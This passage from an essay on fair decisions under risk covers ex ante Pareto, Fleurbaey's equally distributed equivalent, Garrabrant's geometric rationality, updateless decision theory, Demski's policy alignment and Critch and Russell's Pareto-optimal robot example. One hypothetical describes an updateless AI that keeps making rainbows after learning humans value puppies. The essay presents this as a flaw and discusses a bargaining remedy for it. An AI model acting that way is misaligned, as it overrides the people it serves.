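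The second part of the principle covers options that tie in some states. A medicine might give Adam 1 and Bill 0.65 in state 1, but 0.8 to each in state 2. Teresa would prefer the safe medicine in state 1 and be indifferent in state 2, so only the safe medicine is sure never to be the wrong choice. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think it obvious that she should choose it. Three years earlier, Fleurbaey had found a strict preference much less compelling in such a case, because the two options might turn out equally good. The guardians would not unanimously approve the riskier medicine anyway, since Bill expects only 0.725 from it.

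### How much Teresa has to care about equality

Compared with the safe medicine, the risky one leaves the unlucky boy 0.15 worse off and the lucky one 0.20 better off. Teresa will therefore prefer the safe medicine only if she values each unit for the worse-off boy at more than 1⅓ units for the better-off boy. Judges who just add up utilities don't give the worse-off boy that much extra weight, and neither do some judges who care quite a lot about equality.

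The table compares four judges. Each judge applies a formula to each boy's utility and adds up the two scores. The last column gives the utility level both boys would need to have for the judge to consider the outcome exactly as good as the result of the risky medicine.

| Score per boy | Safe medicine | Risky medicine, either state | Equal level as good as the risky result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | 1.60 | 1.65 | 0.825 |
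| $\sqrt{u}$ | 1.79 | 1.81 | 0.816 |
| $\ln u$ | −0.45 | −0.43 | 0.806 |
| $-1/u$ | −2.50 | −2.54 | 0.788 |

Only the last judge prefers the safe medicine. With logarithms, a 1% loss for one boy roughly cancels a 1% gain for the other, which isn't enough to reject the risky medicine. Since the first three judges would choose the risky medicine in either state, they should approve it beforehand under the principle of full information, and they agree with the guardians throughout.

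The verdicts also depend on where the scale starts. Suppose total blindness has a utility of 0.5 and a judge scores only the improvement over blindness. The safe medicine then gives each boy 0.3, and the risky one gives 0.5 and 0.15. The sum of the logarithms is now higher for the safe medicine (−2.41 versus −2.59). So two judges who use the same formula and agree on every fact about the boys' eyesight can still vote differently.

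### A criterion for every kind of risk

The level in the last column is the *equally distributed equivalent*. Fleurbaey uses it to build a general criterion, in which the judge works out this level for each state and then takes the average, weighted by the probabilities of the states:

$$W(\pi) = \sum_s p(s)\, e\bigl(u_1(\pi,s),\dots,u_n(\pi,s)\bigr)$$

Here $p(s)$ is the judge's own probability for state $s$, and $e$ is the equally distributed equivalent. If the judge adds up scores $\varphi(u_i)$, as the judges in the table do, then

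$$e(u_1,\dots,u_n) = \varphi^{-1}\Bigl(\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i \varphi(u_i)\Bigr)$$

For the judge who uses $-1/u$, the risky medicine has an equivalent of 0.788 in both states, so its average is also 0.788, below the safe medicine's 0.8.

Averaging the total scores themselves goes wrong when the boys share the same fate. Suppose a medicine either saves both boys' sight or leaves both severely impaired, with equal probability. Each boy again expects 0.825, both guardians approve, and no inequality can arise. But the average total score is (−2.00 − 3.08)/2 = −2.54, against −2.50 for the safe medicine, so a judge who averages total scores overrules the guardians, because she has applied her dislike of inequality to a risk that creates none. Fleurbaey's criterion gives (1 + 0.65)/2 = 0.825, so a judge who uses it approves the medicine.

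The criterion also distinguishes between risks that look identical to each guardian. In the next table, each boy's chances stay at 50%, and only the correlation between the two boys' outcomes changes.

| How the luck falls | Value for the $-1/u$ judge | Verdict against 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one boy is lucky | 0.788 | Reject |
| Each boy has a separate draw | 0.806 | Approve |
| Both are lucky or neither is | 0.825 | Approve |

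Fleurbaey applies the same reasoning to deadly hazards. Among hazards with the same expected number of deaths, his criterion gives the highest priority to preventing those that are sure to kill somebody, then those that threaten each person independently, and then those that will kill either everyone or no one. He finds the first priority especially intuitive and admits that the last is less so.

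He also proves that a judge has little choice but to use a criterion of this form if she accepts three conditions. She must respect dominance, follow a unanimous preference when there is no risk, and follow unanimous expectations when everyone fares equally well in every state. With a continuity assumption added, the proof has three steps:

1. Every final distribution is exactly as good as some distribution in which everyone has the same level.
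2. By dominance, the judge can replace the distribution in each state with its equal counterpart without changing the value of the policy.
3. Everyone now fares alike in every state, so the judge must follow their shared expectations, which means ranking policies by the average level.

The judge ends up taking averages because the people she judges for do so, not because anyone assumed that she maximises expected utility.

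The main problem with the criterion is that people whom a choice doesn't affect can change the verdict. Suppose Bill will have 0.8 whatever happens, and Adam can choose between a certain 0.8 and an even chance of 1 or 0.65. A judge who gives absolute priority to the worse-off boy rejects the gamble, because it lowers the worse-off boy's expected level from 0.8 to 0.725. If Bill had 0.6 instead, he would be worse off than Adam either way, and the judge would let Adam gamble. It is hard to see why Bill's level should affect whether Adam may gamble. The problem is larger for whole societies, because present choices can't affect the dead either, and a judge who counts them may have to know how well they lived before she can assess a risk taken today.

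Fleurbaey shows that the obvious remedy, ignoring anyone who faces no risk and has nothing at stake, leaves no room for a concern with equality. Suppose Ann and Bob can each have 2 for certain. In Ann's gamble, she gets 4.1 if a coin lands heads and 0.1 if it lands tails, while Bob keeps 2. In the joint gamble, they each get 2.9 on heads and 0.9 on tails. A judge who ignores Bob prefers Ann's gamble to certainty, because Ann expects 2.1. The judge also prefers certainty to the joint gamble, because both people expect only 1.9 from it, so she must prefer Ann's gamble to the joint one. But if she ranks final results by the sum of logarithms, she prefers (2.9, 2.9) to (4.1, 2) after heads and (0.9, 0.9) to (0.1, 2) after tails, so by dominance she must prefer the joint gamble. Only judges who rank policies by a weighted sum of expected utilities can avoid such contradictions.

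Fleurbaey calls this a serious challenge. His best reply is that comparisons with the past may not be so strange. Under some of his criteria, present and future people can take any risk as long as they stay better off than their ancestors in every state. The difficulty arises only when bad luck could leave them worse off than their ancestors, a concern similar to the one behind principles of sustainability.

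### Whether equal chances make the result fairer

So far Teresa has considered only the boys' eyesight. She may also think that the unlucky boy has less to complain about if he had an even chance of full sight. The trial judge in the longboat case gave two reasons for drawing lots, and both could apply here. If equal chances matter only because they prevent favouritism, they give her no reason to choose the risky medicine, since everyone knows that she is impartial. On what Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve call the distributive view, a chance is itself something of value to share out. The unlucky boy still had a fair chance, even though it did nothing for his eyesight.

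If the distributive view is right, Teresa should add the chances to her description of each result, as Broome does for the coin toss. The risky medicine is then better than the pro-Adam medicine in both states, because the unlucky boy at least had a chance. It may be better than the safe medicine too. For the judge who uses $-1/u$, the unlucky boy's extra impairment is a loss of 0.29 and the lucky boy's improvement is a gain of 0.25, so the risky medicine is better if a fair chance is worth more than 0.04. Whatever Teresa decides, she can make the same decision in both states, and her choice will satisfy the principle of full information.

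This makes the argument for the safe medicine less secure. Teresa's preference under certainty came from comparing the safe medicine with the pro-Adam medicine, which gives Bill no chance at all. If she disliked the pro-Adam medicine partly for that reason, she can't assume that she would dislike the risky medicine's result as much. The kind of chance may also matter. If a gene that each boy already carries or lacks will decide which of them benefits, their "equal chances" reflect only Teresa's ignorance. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve note that, on some views, such chances contribute less to fairness than objective ones.

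Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022), in *Accounting for Ex Ante Fairness in Ex Post Welfare Assessment*, a conference talk on work in progress, try to build fair chances into the formula. One of their proposals multiplies the equally distributed equivalent in each state by a factor that is 1 when everyone has the same expectations and falls as those expectations diverge:

$$e \times \frac{\psi^{-1}\bigl(\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i \psi(1 + E_i)\bigr)}{1 + \tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i E_i}$$

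Here $E_i$ is what person $i$ expects under the policy, and $\psi$ is an increasing function that flattens out, such as the logarithm. The proposal concerns consumption, but the boys' utilities can illustrate it. The safe and risky medicines keep their values of 0.800 and 0.788, because both give the boys equal expectations. Under the pro-Adam medicine, Adam expects 1 and Bill 0.65, so the factor is about 0.995 and the value drops to 0.784. A judge who uses this formula agrees with Diamond that an even chance is better than an outright award, and still prefers the safe medicine to both.

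Their other proposal gives more weight in every state to people who had worse expectations. It can justify compensating someone afterwards for having had poor prospects, even if they end up no worse off than anyone else. Bardier and colleagues say that their fairness conditions don't yet narrow the possibilities to a simple family of formulas, so a panel using one would still have to decide how much unequal prospects matter.

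### Whose expectations count

Both boys expect 0.825 from the risky medicine, but only under the names "Adam" and "Bill". The scanner scheme raised the same problem, and Mahtani (2017) argues in *The ex ante pareto principle* that this problem leaves the principle without a definite meaning. The follow-up paper, *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, illustrates this with a doctor who has one dose of medicine for two patients, Alice and Belinda. A full dose is worth 10 to either patient and half a dose 4. The receptionist says that Ms Smith has arrived and Ms Jones is running late, but the doctor doesn't know which of them is Alice. If she gives the full dose to whoever came first, Alice and Belinda each expect 5, compared with 4 if she splits it. But under the names "Ms Smith" and "Ms Jones", the same two patients expect 10 and 0 from the full dose.

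Mahtani objects to allowing only ordinary names, because a doctor might know far more about "Ms Smith" than about "Alice", and because deciding which names count is already a moral choice. New names are also easy to make up. If a coin has rolled under the sofa, "the heads boy" can refer to Adam if it landed heads and Bill if tails, while "the tails boy" refers to the other.

Suppose a policy counts as better for everyone if it is better under at least one set of names. The heads boy and the tails boy each expect 0.825 from the pro-Adam medicine, so it would count as better for both than the safe one, even though Teresa knows that Bill will lose. Mahtani shows that on this reading the principle almost always favours the higher expected total, as a utilitarian would. Few people who accept the principle out of concern for each individual will want it to do so.

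Mahtani prefers to require that the policy be better under every set of names. The risky medicine fails this test, because "the boy who will be unlucky" expects 0.65 from it and 0.8 from the safe medicine. If this reading is right, ex ante Pareto and full information no longer conflict in Teresa's case. The same reading helps Fleurbaey in cases where a choice leaves some people unaffected. If we rename Ann and Bob so that each name might refer to the person who gambles, Ann's gamble is no longer better for everyone than certainty. The principle still applies when everyone fares alike in every state, and in those cases Fleurbaey's criterion also follows the unanimous vote.

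The requirement may be too strict. Bovens (2024), in *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle*, imagines a dose that is worth 1 to one patient but almost nothing to each of two patients who share it. Tossing a coin for it seems clearly right, and both patients want the toss. But if the loser can be named "Ms Unlucky", the toss is no longer better under every set of names, so the principle doesn't support it. Mahtani (2024), in *Replies to commentators*, agrees that the principle will settle fewer cases than people expect, but argues that the old version can't be kept because it is incoherent.

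A judge may not need the principle to defend the toss in Bovens's example, so the example is less damaging than it seems. If half a dose is worth 0.01 and she adds up square roots, giving the whole dose to one patient scores 1 in either state and splitting it scores 0.2, so dominance is enough to recommend the toss. The dispute about names is still open. In January 2025, Gustafsson and Kacper Kowalczyk defended the principle against Mahtani's argument in *Ex Ante Pareto and the Opaque-Identity Puzzle* (*Journal of Philosophy*).

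### Whether caution should affect the comparison

The figure of 0.8 comes from the guardians' willingness to gamble. Suppose they were more cautious and would give up the safe medicine only for a 60% chance of full sight. The boys would see as well as before under either medicine, but the considerable impairment would have a utility of 0.65 + (0.6 × 0.35) = 0.86, and both guardians would vote against the risky medicine. The judge who uses logarithms would also switch to the safe medicine, even if she knew the state.

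Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020), in *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*, show that dominance and respect for each person's own preferences under risk are together inconsistent with a view some people will hold, that an attitude to risk shouldn't affect a comparison in which no risk is left. Their argument uses two people, one bold and one cautious, who rank all certain results in the same way, and two policies between which only the bold person is indifferent. In any given state no risk is left, so on this view each policy leaves the two people equally well off. By dominance, each policy must also be equally good for both of them in advance. Since the two policies are equally good for the bold person, they must be equally good for the cautious one as well, which contradicts the cautious person's preference.

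An evaluator could give up dominance and compare the certain incomes that people would accept in place of their prospects. Suppose one person has an equal chance of getting 10,000 or 40,000, and is cautious enough to accept a certain 22,500 instead. Another has an equal chance of getting 9,000 or 37,000 and cares only about the average, which is 23,000. The second person counts as better off in advance, although the first will have more money in either state. On this approach, a government might plan a course that makes people less cautious at their own expense, knowing that it would want to cancel the course whichever state occurred. Fleurbaey and Zuber consider this the least attractive option.

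They find two others reasonable. The evaluator can treat caution as a burden that makes someone worse off even when no risk remains. Or she can score everyone on a common scale that ignores their attitudes to risk, so she will sometimes overrule them. The choice matters for Fleurbaey's criterion, because the same contradiction arises for groups even if the evaluator follows unanimous expectations only when everyone ends up equally well off. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve use the guardians' utilities to decide which boy is worse off, so attitudes to risk affect the comparison. But their scale makes a cautious guardian's boy look better off with the considerable impairment, at 0.86 instead of 0.8, so it doesn't treat caution as a burden.

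### Acting as someone's agent

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve chose children so that respect for autonomy wouldn't complicate the case. If Adam and Bill were adults who knew as much as Teresa and asked for the risky medicine, she might seem to owe it to them. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve doubt this, partly because the people asking lack relevant information. In *The Puzzle of Ex Ante Efficiency*, Adler similarly distinguishes what people would approve with their current beliefs from what they would consent to with full information. But missing information alone isn't enough to set aside people's choices, because patients never know how an operation will turn out and surgeons still need their consent. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's other reason is better. Autonomy covers only the choices that a person has a right to make, and the medicine belongs to Teresa.

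They make an exception for agents. If Adam and Bill had each engaged Teresa to promote his expected interests, she might well have good reason to give them the medicine they both wanted. They see the members of the Task Force that advised against routine mammograms in 2009 as agents of this kind, and also as public officials with a duty to the women who would end up worst off.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve suggest a policy that would have respected both roles. The health service could move money from services that benefit every woman a little into better screening equipment or training, which would reduce false alarms. Screening would then no longer be an expected net burden, and doctors could honestly recommend it. Every woman might still expect to benefit slightly less from the whole package than from the old services without routine screening. But the package would prevent many early deaths,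 and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think this could give officials reason to choose it.

Whether an AI is an agent in this sense depends on what its overseers have asked it to do and on who owns the resources it hands out. In the flu example, the nurses work for the five hospitals, and each hospital's overseer approves the AI's policy to advance that hospital's expected interests. An AI with this mandate is much like an agent, and has good reason to follow the shared vote even if a judge would dislike the result. If a health ministry employed the nurses and bought the AI to serve the public, the AI's position would be closer to the Task Force's. The policy wouldn't then be justified just because every hospital expected to gain.

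The case for treating the AI as an agent is weaker if the people who bear the risk haven't authorised anyone to take it. A hospital's overseer can accept a gamble with the hospital's budget, but it is less clear that they can accept one with a patient's sight. An AI that acts for several parties also can't serve each party's interests once the state is known, because Adam's guardian would then want it to give the risky medicine and Bill's guardian would want it to give the safe one. It can act for both only by serving the expected interests they shared when they voted, so its mandate has to include a rule that the vote still binds them after they learn the state.

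## A couple's plan for moving house

A vote that still binds people after they learn the state will sometimes leave one of them much worse off. In 2022 Scott Garrabrant, who works on the mathematical foundations of AI, argued that keeping to such a vote can be reasonable, using the example of a married couple. Alice and Bob want to buy a house and live in it for the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta, but Bob's preference for Boston is much stronger, so they would move there if those were the only options. But there is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job offer in California next week. He would much rather live there than in either city, and Alice likes it about as much as Boston.

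If the offer comes, they will go to California. If it doesn't, they plan to go to Atlanta, because Bob does so well in the 80% of cases where the offer comes that it seems only fair to let Alice have her way when it doesn't.

This plan violates independence. The couple rank Boston above Atlanta, but they rank an 80% chance of California with a 20% chance of Atlanta above the same chance of California with a 20% chance of Boston.

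### How the couple's rule reaches Atlanta

Garrabrant calls the couple's way of choosing *geometric rationality*. A group that follows it ranks plans by the geometric mean of its members' expected utilities, with a weight for each member:

$$G(\pi) = E[u_A(\pi)]^{w_A} \times E[u_B(\pi)]^{w_B}, \qquad w_A + w_B = 1$$

If the weights are equal, this gives the same ranking as the plain product, which Epstein and Segal used for health and money. Doubling all of Bob's utilities doubles every score but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the couple needn't compare his units with hers. They do need a zero point for each person, which here is what that person gets if the couple fails to agree. Any acceptable plan must give each person more than their zero point.

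Garrabrant gives no numbers for the case, so these are only an illustration:

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Alice | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

Without California, Boston wins by 0.12 to 0.06. With an 80% chance of California, the two plans compare as follows:

| If there is no offer | Bob expects | Alice expects | Product |
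|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.82 | 0.16 + (0.2 × 0.6) = 0.28 | 0.230 |
| Boston | 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.6) = 0.92 | 0.16 + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.20 | 0.184 |

The product rule responds to proportional changes in utility. If California is impossible, Bob loses five-sixths of his utility when the couple choose Atlanta over Boston. As part of the plan, the same choice lowers his expected utility by only 11% and raises Alice's by 40%. With these numbers, the plan ending in Atlanta wins whenever the chance of an offer is above one in six. A couple who added up their utilities instead would choose Boston either way (0.8 for Boston against 0.7 for Atlanta without California, and 1.12 against 1.10 with it).

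If the offer doesn't come and the couple reapply their rule, California drops out of the calculation and Boston wins again, by 0.12 to 0.06. Alice is still happy with Atlanta. Bob isn't, but he preferred the plan ending in Boston all along. Neither has changed their mind, but their shared rule now conflicts with the plan. This happens only in this state, since the rule still picks California if the offer comes, although Alice would then rather be in Atlanta.

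The reversal remains even if the couple can draw lots between the two cities after losing the offer. Under the best plan, they would still move to Atlanta for certain, but if they applied the rule afresh at that point, Atlanta would have only a 35% chance.

### Paying to change the plan

A money pump is a series of trades that someone accepts one by one and that leaves them paying for something they could have had for free. Suppose a dealer lets the couple choose between "California, or else Atlanta" and "California, or else Boston". They choose the first. The California offer falls through, and the dealer offers to switch them to Boston for a penny. If they apply their rule afresh, they accept and end up in Boston a penny poorer, though they could have chosen the second plan for free. They would still switch under this rule even if doing so reduced each one's utility in Boston by 29%.

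*On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 essay, uses a 1988 result by the economist Peter Hammond to show what this argument assumes. Hammond proved that people must satisfy independence if they always carry out their plans and always base their choices only on what can still happen. The couple can therefore violate independence and avoid the trap, as long as they carry out their plans and also consider what can no longer happen.

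They could instead keep the second habit and plan around it by choosing Boston from the start, since they know they would switch to it later. Their score would then be 0.184 instead of 0.230. In a response to the essay, the philosopher Elliott Thornley points out that people who plan like this can still end up paying for something they could have kept for free.

Garrabrant answers that the couple turn the dealer down because they don't want to switch. They are *updateless*, meaning they follow the policy that looked best beforehand even after learning which state they are in. Bob stood to gain a great deal in the states where the offer came, and the couple still count those states when deciding what is fair in this one. In a December 2022 comment that the essay quotes, Garrabrant goes further and calls expected utility maximisation a mistake. Every argument for it that Garrabrant knows of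 assumes that people stop caring about possibilities their observations have ruled out.

Many decision theorists are unconvinced. Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* lists sticking to a plan among the influential objections to such arguments, but still defends a money-pump argument for independence. Thornley sums up the book's case as a dilemma. When the time comes to carry out the plan, either you act against your current preferences, which seems irrational, or you have changed your preferences, which doesn't defend your original ones. The essay's reply is that your preferences may have been about the whole course of events from the start, in which case they haven't changed.

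That reply works for the couple considered as a unit. Judged from the time of the vote, the plan ending in Atlanta scores 0.230 both before and after they lose the offer. But the reply gives Bob little reason to stick to the plan, since he has preferred Boston to Atlanta throughout. A person who sticks to a plan alone bears the resulting loss, but when a couple stick to one, the loss may fall on the partner who argued against it.

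Garrabrant also applies the idea to couples who never made a plan. Suppose Alice and Bob had already decided on California when the money for the job disappeared overnight. They might then move to Atlanta, reasoning that they would have agreed to do so if they had thought about it. Bob has much less reason to accept this than a plan he actually made, since he can fairly say that he never agreed to it and that nobody knows what he would have asked for in return.

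### Possible selves and actual people

The couple's attitude comes from updateless decision theory, a theory of choice for a single agent that Wei Dai proposed in 2009. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) describe it as taking the action you would have committed to in advance, had you considered your current situation. Their main example is the "counterfactual mugging", in which a being that predicts you perfectly tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the being asks you for \$10. If it lands tails, the being gives you \$100, but only if you would have paid after heads. Once you have seen heads, paying just loses you \$10. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying has an expected value of (0.5 × 100) − (0.5 × 10) = \$45, so an updateless agent pays.

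Demski and colleagues remark that one can think of paying in the counterfactual mugging as maximising total welfare across your possible selves. The coin matters there because what you do after heads affects what you get after tails. The couple's case is different, since Bob gets the same job and the same house in California wherever the couple would have gone without an offer. An agent with a single utility function would therefore make the same choice here with or without updating. The couple's choice depends on the lost possibility only because their rule multiplies two people's expected utilities.

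### An AI that acts on a person's own beliefs

In *Policy Alignment* (2018), Abram Demski applies the updateless idea to a person and an AI that works for them. A common proposal is that the AI should learn what the person values and then pursue it using its own beliefs, which may be more accurate. Demski would have the AI follow the policy that is best by the person's own probabilities and utilities:

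$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_s p_H(s)\, u_H(\pi, s)$$

Here $p_H$ is the human's prior and $u_H$ is the human's utility. Suppose a plan will either gain 10 or lose 10. The AI thinks the plan has a 90% chance of working, the human thinks 10%, and there is no time to find out who is right. The plan's expected value is +8 under the AI's beliefs and −8 under the human's. The first kind of AI goes ahead with the plan, but Demski's doesn't.

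Such an AI can still use what it knows. One critic asked about an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers but has no chance to explain how it knows them. Demski answered that it will buy the ticket if the human considers it reliable about lottery tickets, because the human's beliefs then favour letting it buy. If the human has good reason to think it unreliable, it won't buy the ticket, and Demski thinks it shouldn't.

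The proposal also means the AI doesn't need to infer a person's probabilities and utilities separately, because the formula uses only the product of the two. Separating them would be difficult. Someone who takes no precautions against floods may think a flood unlikely, or may not care much what happens in one, and the AI can't tell which from their choices alone.

A panel that uses the product rule keeps that advantage. Each factor in the product is one overseer's expected gain over the fallback, so the AI can still learn each overseer's beliefs and values as a package. Demski and colleagues show that an agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, provided that a policy's value depends only on the agent's resulting behaviour. A policy that includes rewriting then scores the same as one that produces the same behaviour without it. This holds however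 behaviour is scored, so the result also covers an AI that picks a whole plan for Alice and Bob by the product rule. Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying, because no powerful agent could work out its whole policy in one calculation. An AI that instead recalculated the couple's product at each step would take them to Boston.

The endorsement doesn't carry over from the case with one human. There, the AI follows the policy the human considers best, but neither Alice nor Bob considers the Atlanta plan best. Alice's favourite is to go to Atlanta whatever happens, which is worth 0.6 to her, and Bob's is the plan ending in Boston. They both approve the Atlanta plan as a compromise only because it is better than having no agreement. Policy alignment therefore doesn't determine what the AI should do for them until somebody has chosen a fairness rule and a fallback, and the fallback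 can change which plan wins. If having no agreement were worth −0.5 to Alice instead of 0, her gains would be 0.78 under the Atlanta plan and 0.70 under the Boston plan. Boston would then win by 0.644 to 0.640, and Alice would get less because having no agreement would be worse for her.

### Rewriting the couple's preferences

Some critics say the couple don't violate independence, because their utility can depend on facts such as whether an offer came, as well as on the city. The couple can rank "Atlanta after losing the offer" above "Boston after losing the offer", yet rank Boston above Atlanta if there was never a job. These are different outcomes, so a couple with these preferences can maximise expected utility and never fall for the dealer's trick.

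This is much like Broome's redescription of the coin toss, and *On The Independence Axiom* repeats the worry that such a move leaves the axiom without content. The couple's case also has a more specific problem. If the chance of an offer had been 10% instead of 80%, the product rule would have favoured ending in Boston, by 0.128 to 0.106. Yet the facts would have been the same, since in both cases an offer was possible but didn't come. Either the utility function has to include the chance of an offer as well as the facts, or the couple need a new function whenever that chance changes.

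Still, a couple who face this decision once need only one such function, and a weighted sum of their utilities is enough. If they always count each unit of Alice's utility as worth two of Bob's, Atlanta scores 1.3, Boston 1.0 and California 1.4. They therefore plan to go to California if they can and to Atlanta if they can't, both before and after they hear about the job. Any weight on Alice's utility between 1.25 and 2.25 gives the same plan. A panel could likewise use the product rule to choose a plan and then give the AI fixed weights that reproduce it. The AI would be an ordinary expected utility maximiser with no reason to reverse its plan. The violation of independence would then appear only when different votes are compared, because a couple who never had a chance of California would have chosen different weights.

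### Bob's reason to reopen the deal

Bob has still gained nothing from the plan. The offer is gone, and he is about to spend his life in a city worth 0.1 to him instead of 0.6. If changing the plan takes both their votes, Alice will refuse. But if either of them can cancel it and start bargaining again, Bob is in a strong position, because he would lose only 0.1 by giving up Atlanta, while she would lose 0.6. The plan's security therefore depends on the rule for reopening it, and that rule matters even more when people can bargain again while a policy is running.

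The couple might avoid the problem if Bob could compensate Alice. Suppose they can transfer utility one for one. They agree to move to Boston if there is no offer, and Bob transfers 0.1125 to Alice if they go to California. He then expects 0.83 and she expects 0.29, so both do better than under the Atlanta plan (0.82 and 0.28). If they lose the offer, applying the rule again also picks Boston, so there is no reversal. Bob now compensates Alice when he is lucky, and although he may still be tempted to break his promise, he at least has enough to keep it. Garrabrant accepts that a couple who could compensate each other like this should maximise the sum of their utilities, and chose a decision as big as a lifelong home because such compensation may not be possible. Companies that share an AI can often pay each other, so they should try that first.

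### How long to keep the same prior

Demski has doubts about staying updateless forever. In the discussion of *Policy Alignment*, Demski accepts the proposal only as much as updateless decision theory, "which is not entirely". Demski also finds it unclear whether a person's present beliefs contain anything worth locking in permanently.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) develops the worry with a variant of the mugging. The being comes back every week to ask for another \$100 because of the same coin toss. It would have paid \$10,000 a week if the coin had landed the other way. By the original prior, the hundredth payment is as good a deal as the first. Demski expects many people to feel by then that they are wasting money on a world that never existed. A prior broad enough to learn from will also contain strange possibilities, and an agent that never updates may keep making sacrifices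 for them. Demski adds that "we aren't certain what 'our prior' is", and that we should be able to revise it as we find out.

Demski also takes up an idea from Garrabrant and a researcher known as Diffractor, that the possible worlds should bargain with each other. If you have \$500, the being will come five times, and you want to maximise the product of your final wealth in the two worlds, the best choice is to pay exactly twice, which leaves \$300 in one world and \$20,500 in the other. Paying every time would leave you with nothing in the first world, making the product zero. The couple's rule lacks this safeguard because it averages over states before it multiplies, so it protects Bob's overall expectation but not what he gets in the state where he loses.

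*Geometric UDT* (2025) turns the suggestion into a definite proposal. In its example, an AI thinks humans are equally likely to value rainbows or puppies. Filling a universe with rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows, filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, and the wrong one is worth nothing. Whichever they value, they care as much about what the AI would have done if they had valued the other as about what it actually does. Always making rainbows is therefore worth 200 if they value rainbows and nothing if they value puppies, for an expected value of 100. Giving humans what they turn out to want has an expected value of 95. An updateless AI therefore makes rainbows even after learning that humans love puppies.

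Demski's remedy is to treat the two hypotheses as parties to a bargain. The fallback is what an AI that does update would do. The bargaining AI maximises the product of the two hypotheses' gains over that fallback. This rules out always making rainbows, because the puppy hypothesis would get 0 instead of 90. One critic replied that if people care about both cases equally, the AI is right to make rainbows because they are easier to make. Demski agrees that this would follow if people valued an even mixture, but here the even odds represent uncertainty about their true values, and making rainbows would be a disaster if those turned out to be puppies.

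If two hypotheses are exact opposites, no policy can give both a gain, so the proposal's product can't reward policies that help all the other hypotheses. A panel that used the product rule would have the same weakness if two overseers had exactly opposed aims.

Alice and Bob may have trouble telling two kinds of news apart. Their plan already covers losing the offer, so that gives them no reason to drop it. Learning that the chance of an offer was never 80% could give them a reason, since they would have planned on Boston if the chance had been below one in six. But the same event can bring both kinds of news. Suppose they had thought there was a 90% probability that the chance was 80%, and a 10% probability that it was only 10%. After losing the offer, they should put the probability that it was only 10% at one in three. Bob can then argue in good faith that they based the plan on a mistake,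 and Alice can reply that he would never have raised this if the offer had come.

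## A robot that divides a cake

The couple voting on where to live agreed on how likely the job offer was. The overseers of an AI system will often disagree about the facts, and a long discussion may not resolve their disagreement. In 2017, Critch and Russell worked out how a machine shared by such people must act so that no other policy looks better to all of them.

In this example, a different Alice and Bob own a robot that will soon divide a cake between them. Neither has seen the cake. Alice is 90% sure it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Each knows what the other thinks, and neither has changed their mind. To each of them, a whole cake is worth 30, half a cake 20 and no cake 0.

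One policy gives the whole cake to whoever guessed the colour right. Alice expects (0.9 × 30) + (0.1 × 0) = 27 from this bet, and so does Bob. Cutting the cake in half would give each of them 20 for certain. If an even split is the fallback, they both vote for the bet.

Neither of them cares what colour the cake is. Critch and Russell compare them to two people who bet \$100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The answer would otherwise not affect anything they do, but now the person holding the money needs it to decide whom to pay. In an earlier version, from *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), the two disagree only about whether the robot's camera will give the cake a red or a green tint.

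The bet appeals to them only because they disagree so much. Half a cake is worth two-thirds as much to each of them as a whole one, so each must be more than two-thirds sure of winning to prefer the bet. If they were only 60% sure, the bet would be worth 18 to each, and both would prefer to split the cake.

### Why fixed weights rule out the bet

Under Harsanyi's theorem, the robot should maximise a weighted sum of the two utilities, but the theorem assumes that everyone shares the same probabilities. Suppose the robot maximises such a sum anyway, with a weight of $r$ on Alice's utility and $1-r$ on Bob's. When the robot sees the cake, giving it all to Alice scores $30r$, giving it all to Bob scores $30(1-r)$, and cutting it in half scores 20 whatever $r$ is.

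So Alice gets everything if $r$ is above 2/3, Bob gets everything if $r$ is below 1/3, and in between they get half each. The colour doesn't affect any of these scores. At exactly 2/3, giving Alice everything ties with splitting the cake, and the robot could let the colour break the tie. But Bob then never gets more than half, so he can't expect more than 20. The same goes for Alice at exactly 1/3. No fixed weighting of the two utilities produces the bet, and every policy that uses one is worse than the bet for Alice, Bob or both. This is Critch and Russell's Proposition 1.

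The robot has nine possible policies if it doesn't randomise. Five of them are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is better for one person without being worse for the other. The table shows those five, followed by the even split.

| If the cake is red | If the cake is green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 |
| All to Alice | Half each | 29 | 18 |
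| All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| Half each | All to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| All to Bob | All to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| Half each | Half each | 20 | 20 |

Apart from ties, fixed weights can produce only the first, fifth and sixth rows. An owner who wants both people to benefit must choose the even split, which both like less than the bet.

### Weights that follow the predictions

Critch and Russell's main theorem describes all the Pareto-optimal policies. Write $o$ for everything the robot has observed so far. A policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if, for some starting weights $w_A$ and $w_B$, it always takes an action $a$ that maximises

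$$w_A\, p_A(o)\, E_A[u_A \mid o, a] \;+\; w_B\, p_B(o)\, E_B[u_B \mid o, a]$$

Here $p_A(o)$ is the probability that Alice gave to those observations, given what the robot had done. $E_A[u_A \mid o, a]$ is the utility she would expect from the action after seeing them, if the robot sticks to its policy from then on. The robot thus uses each person's own beliefs to work out what is good for them, and multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot observed.

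Suppose the starting weights are equal and the cake is red. Alice gave this a probability of 0.9 and Bob gave it 0.1, so the scores are:

- all to Alice: 0.9 × 30 = 27
- half each: (0.9 × 20) + (0.1 × 20) = 20
- all to Bob: 0.1 × 30 = 3

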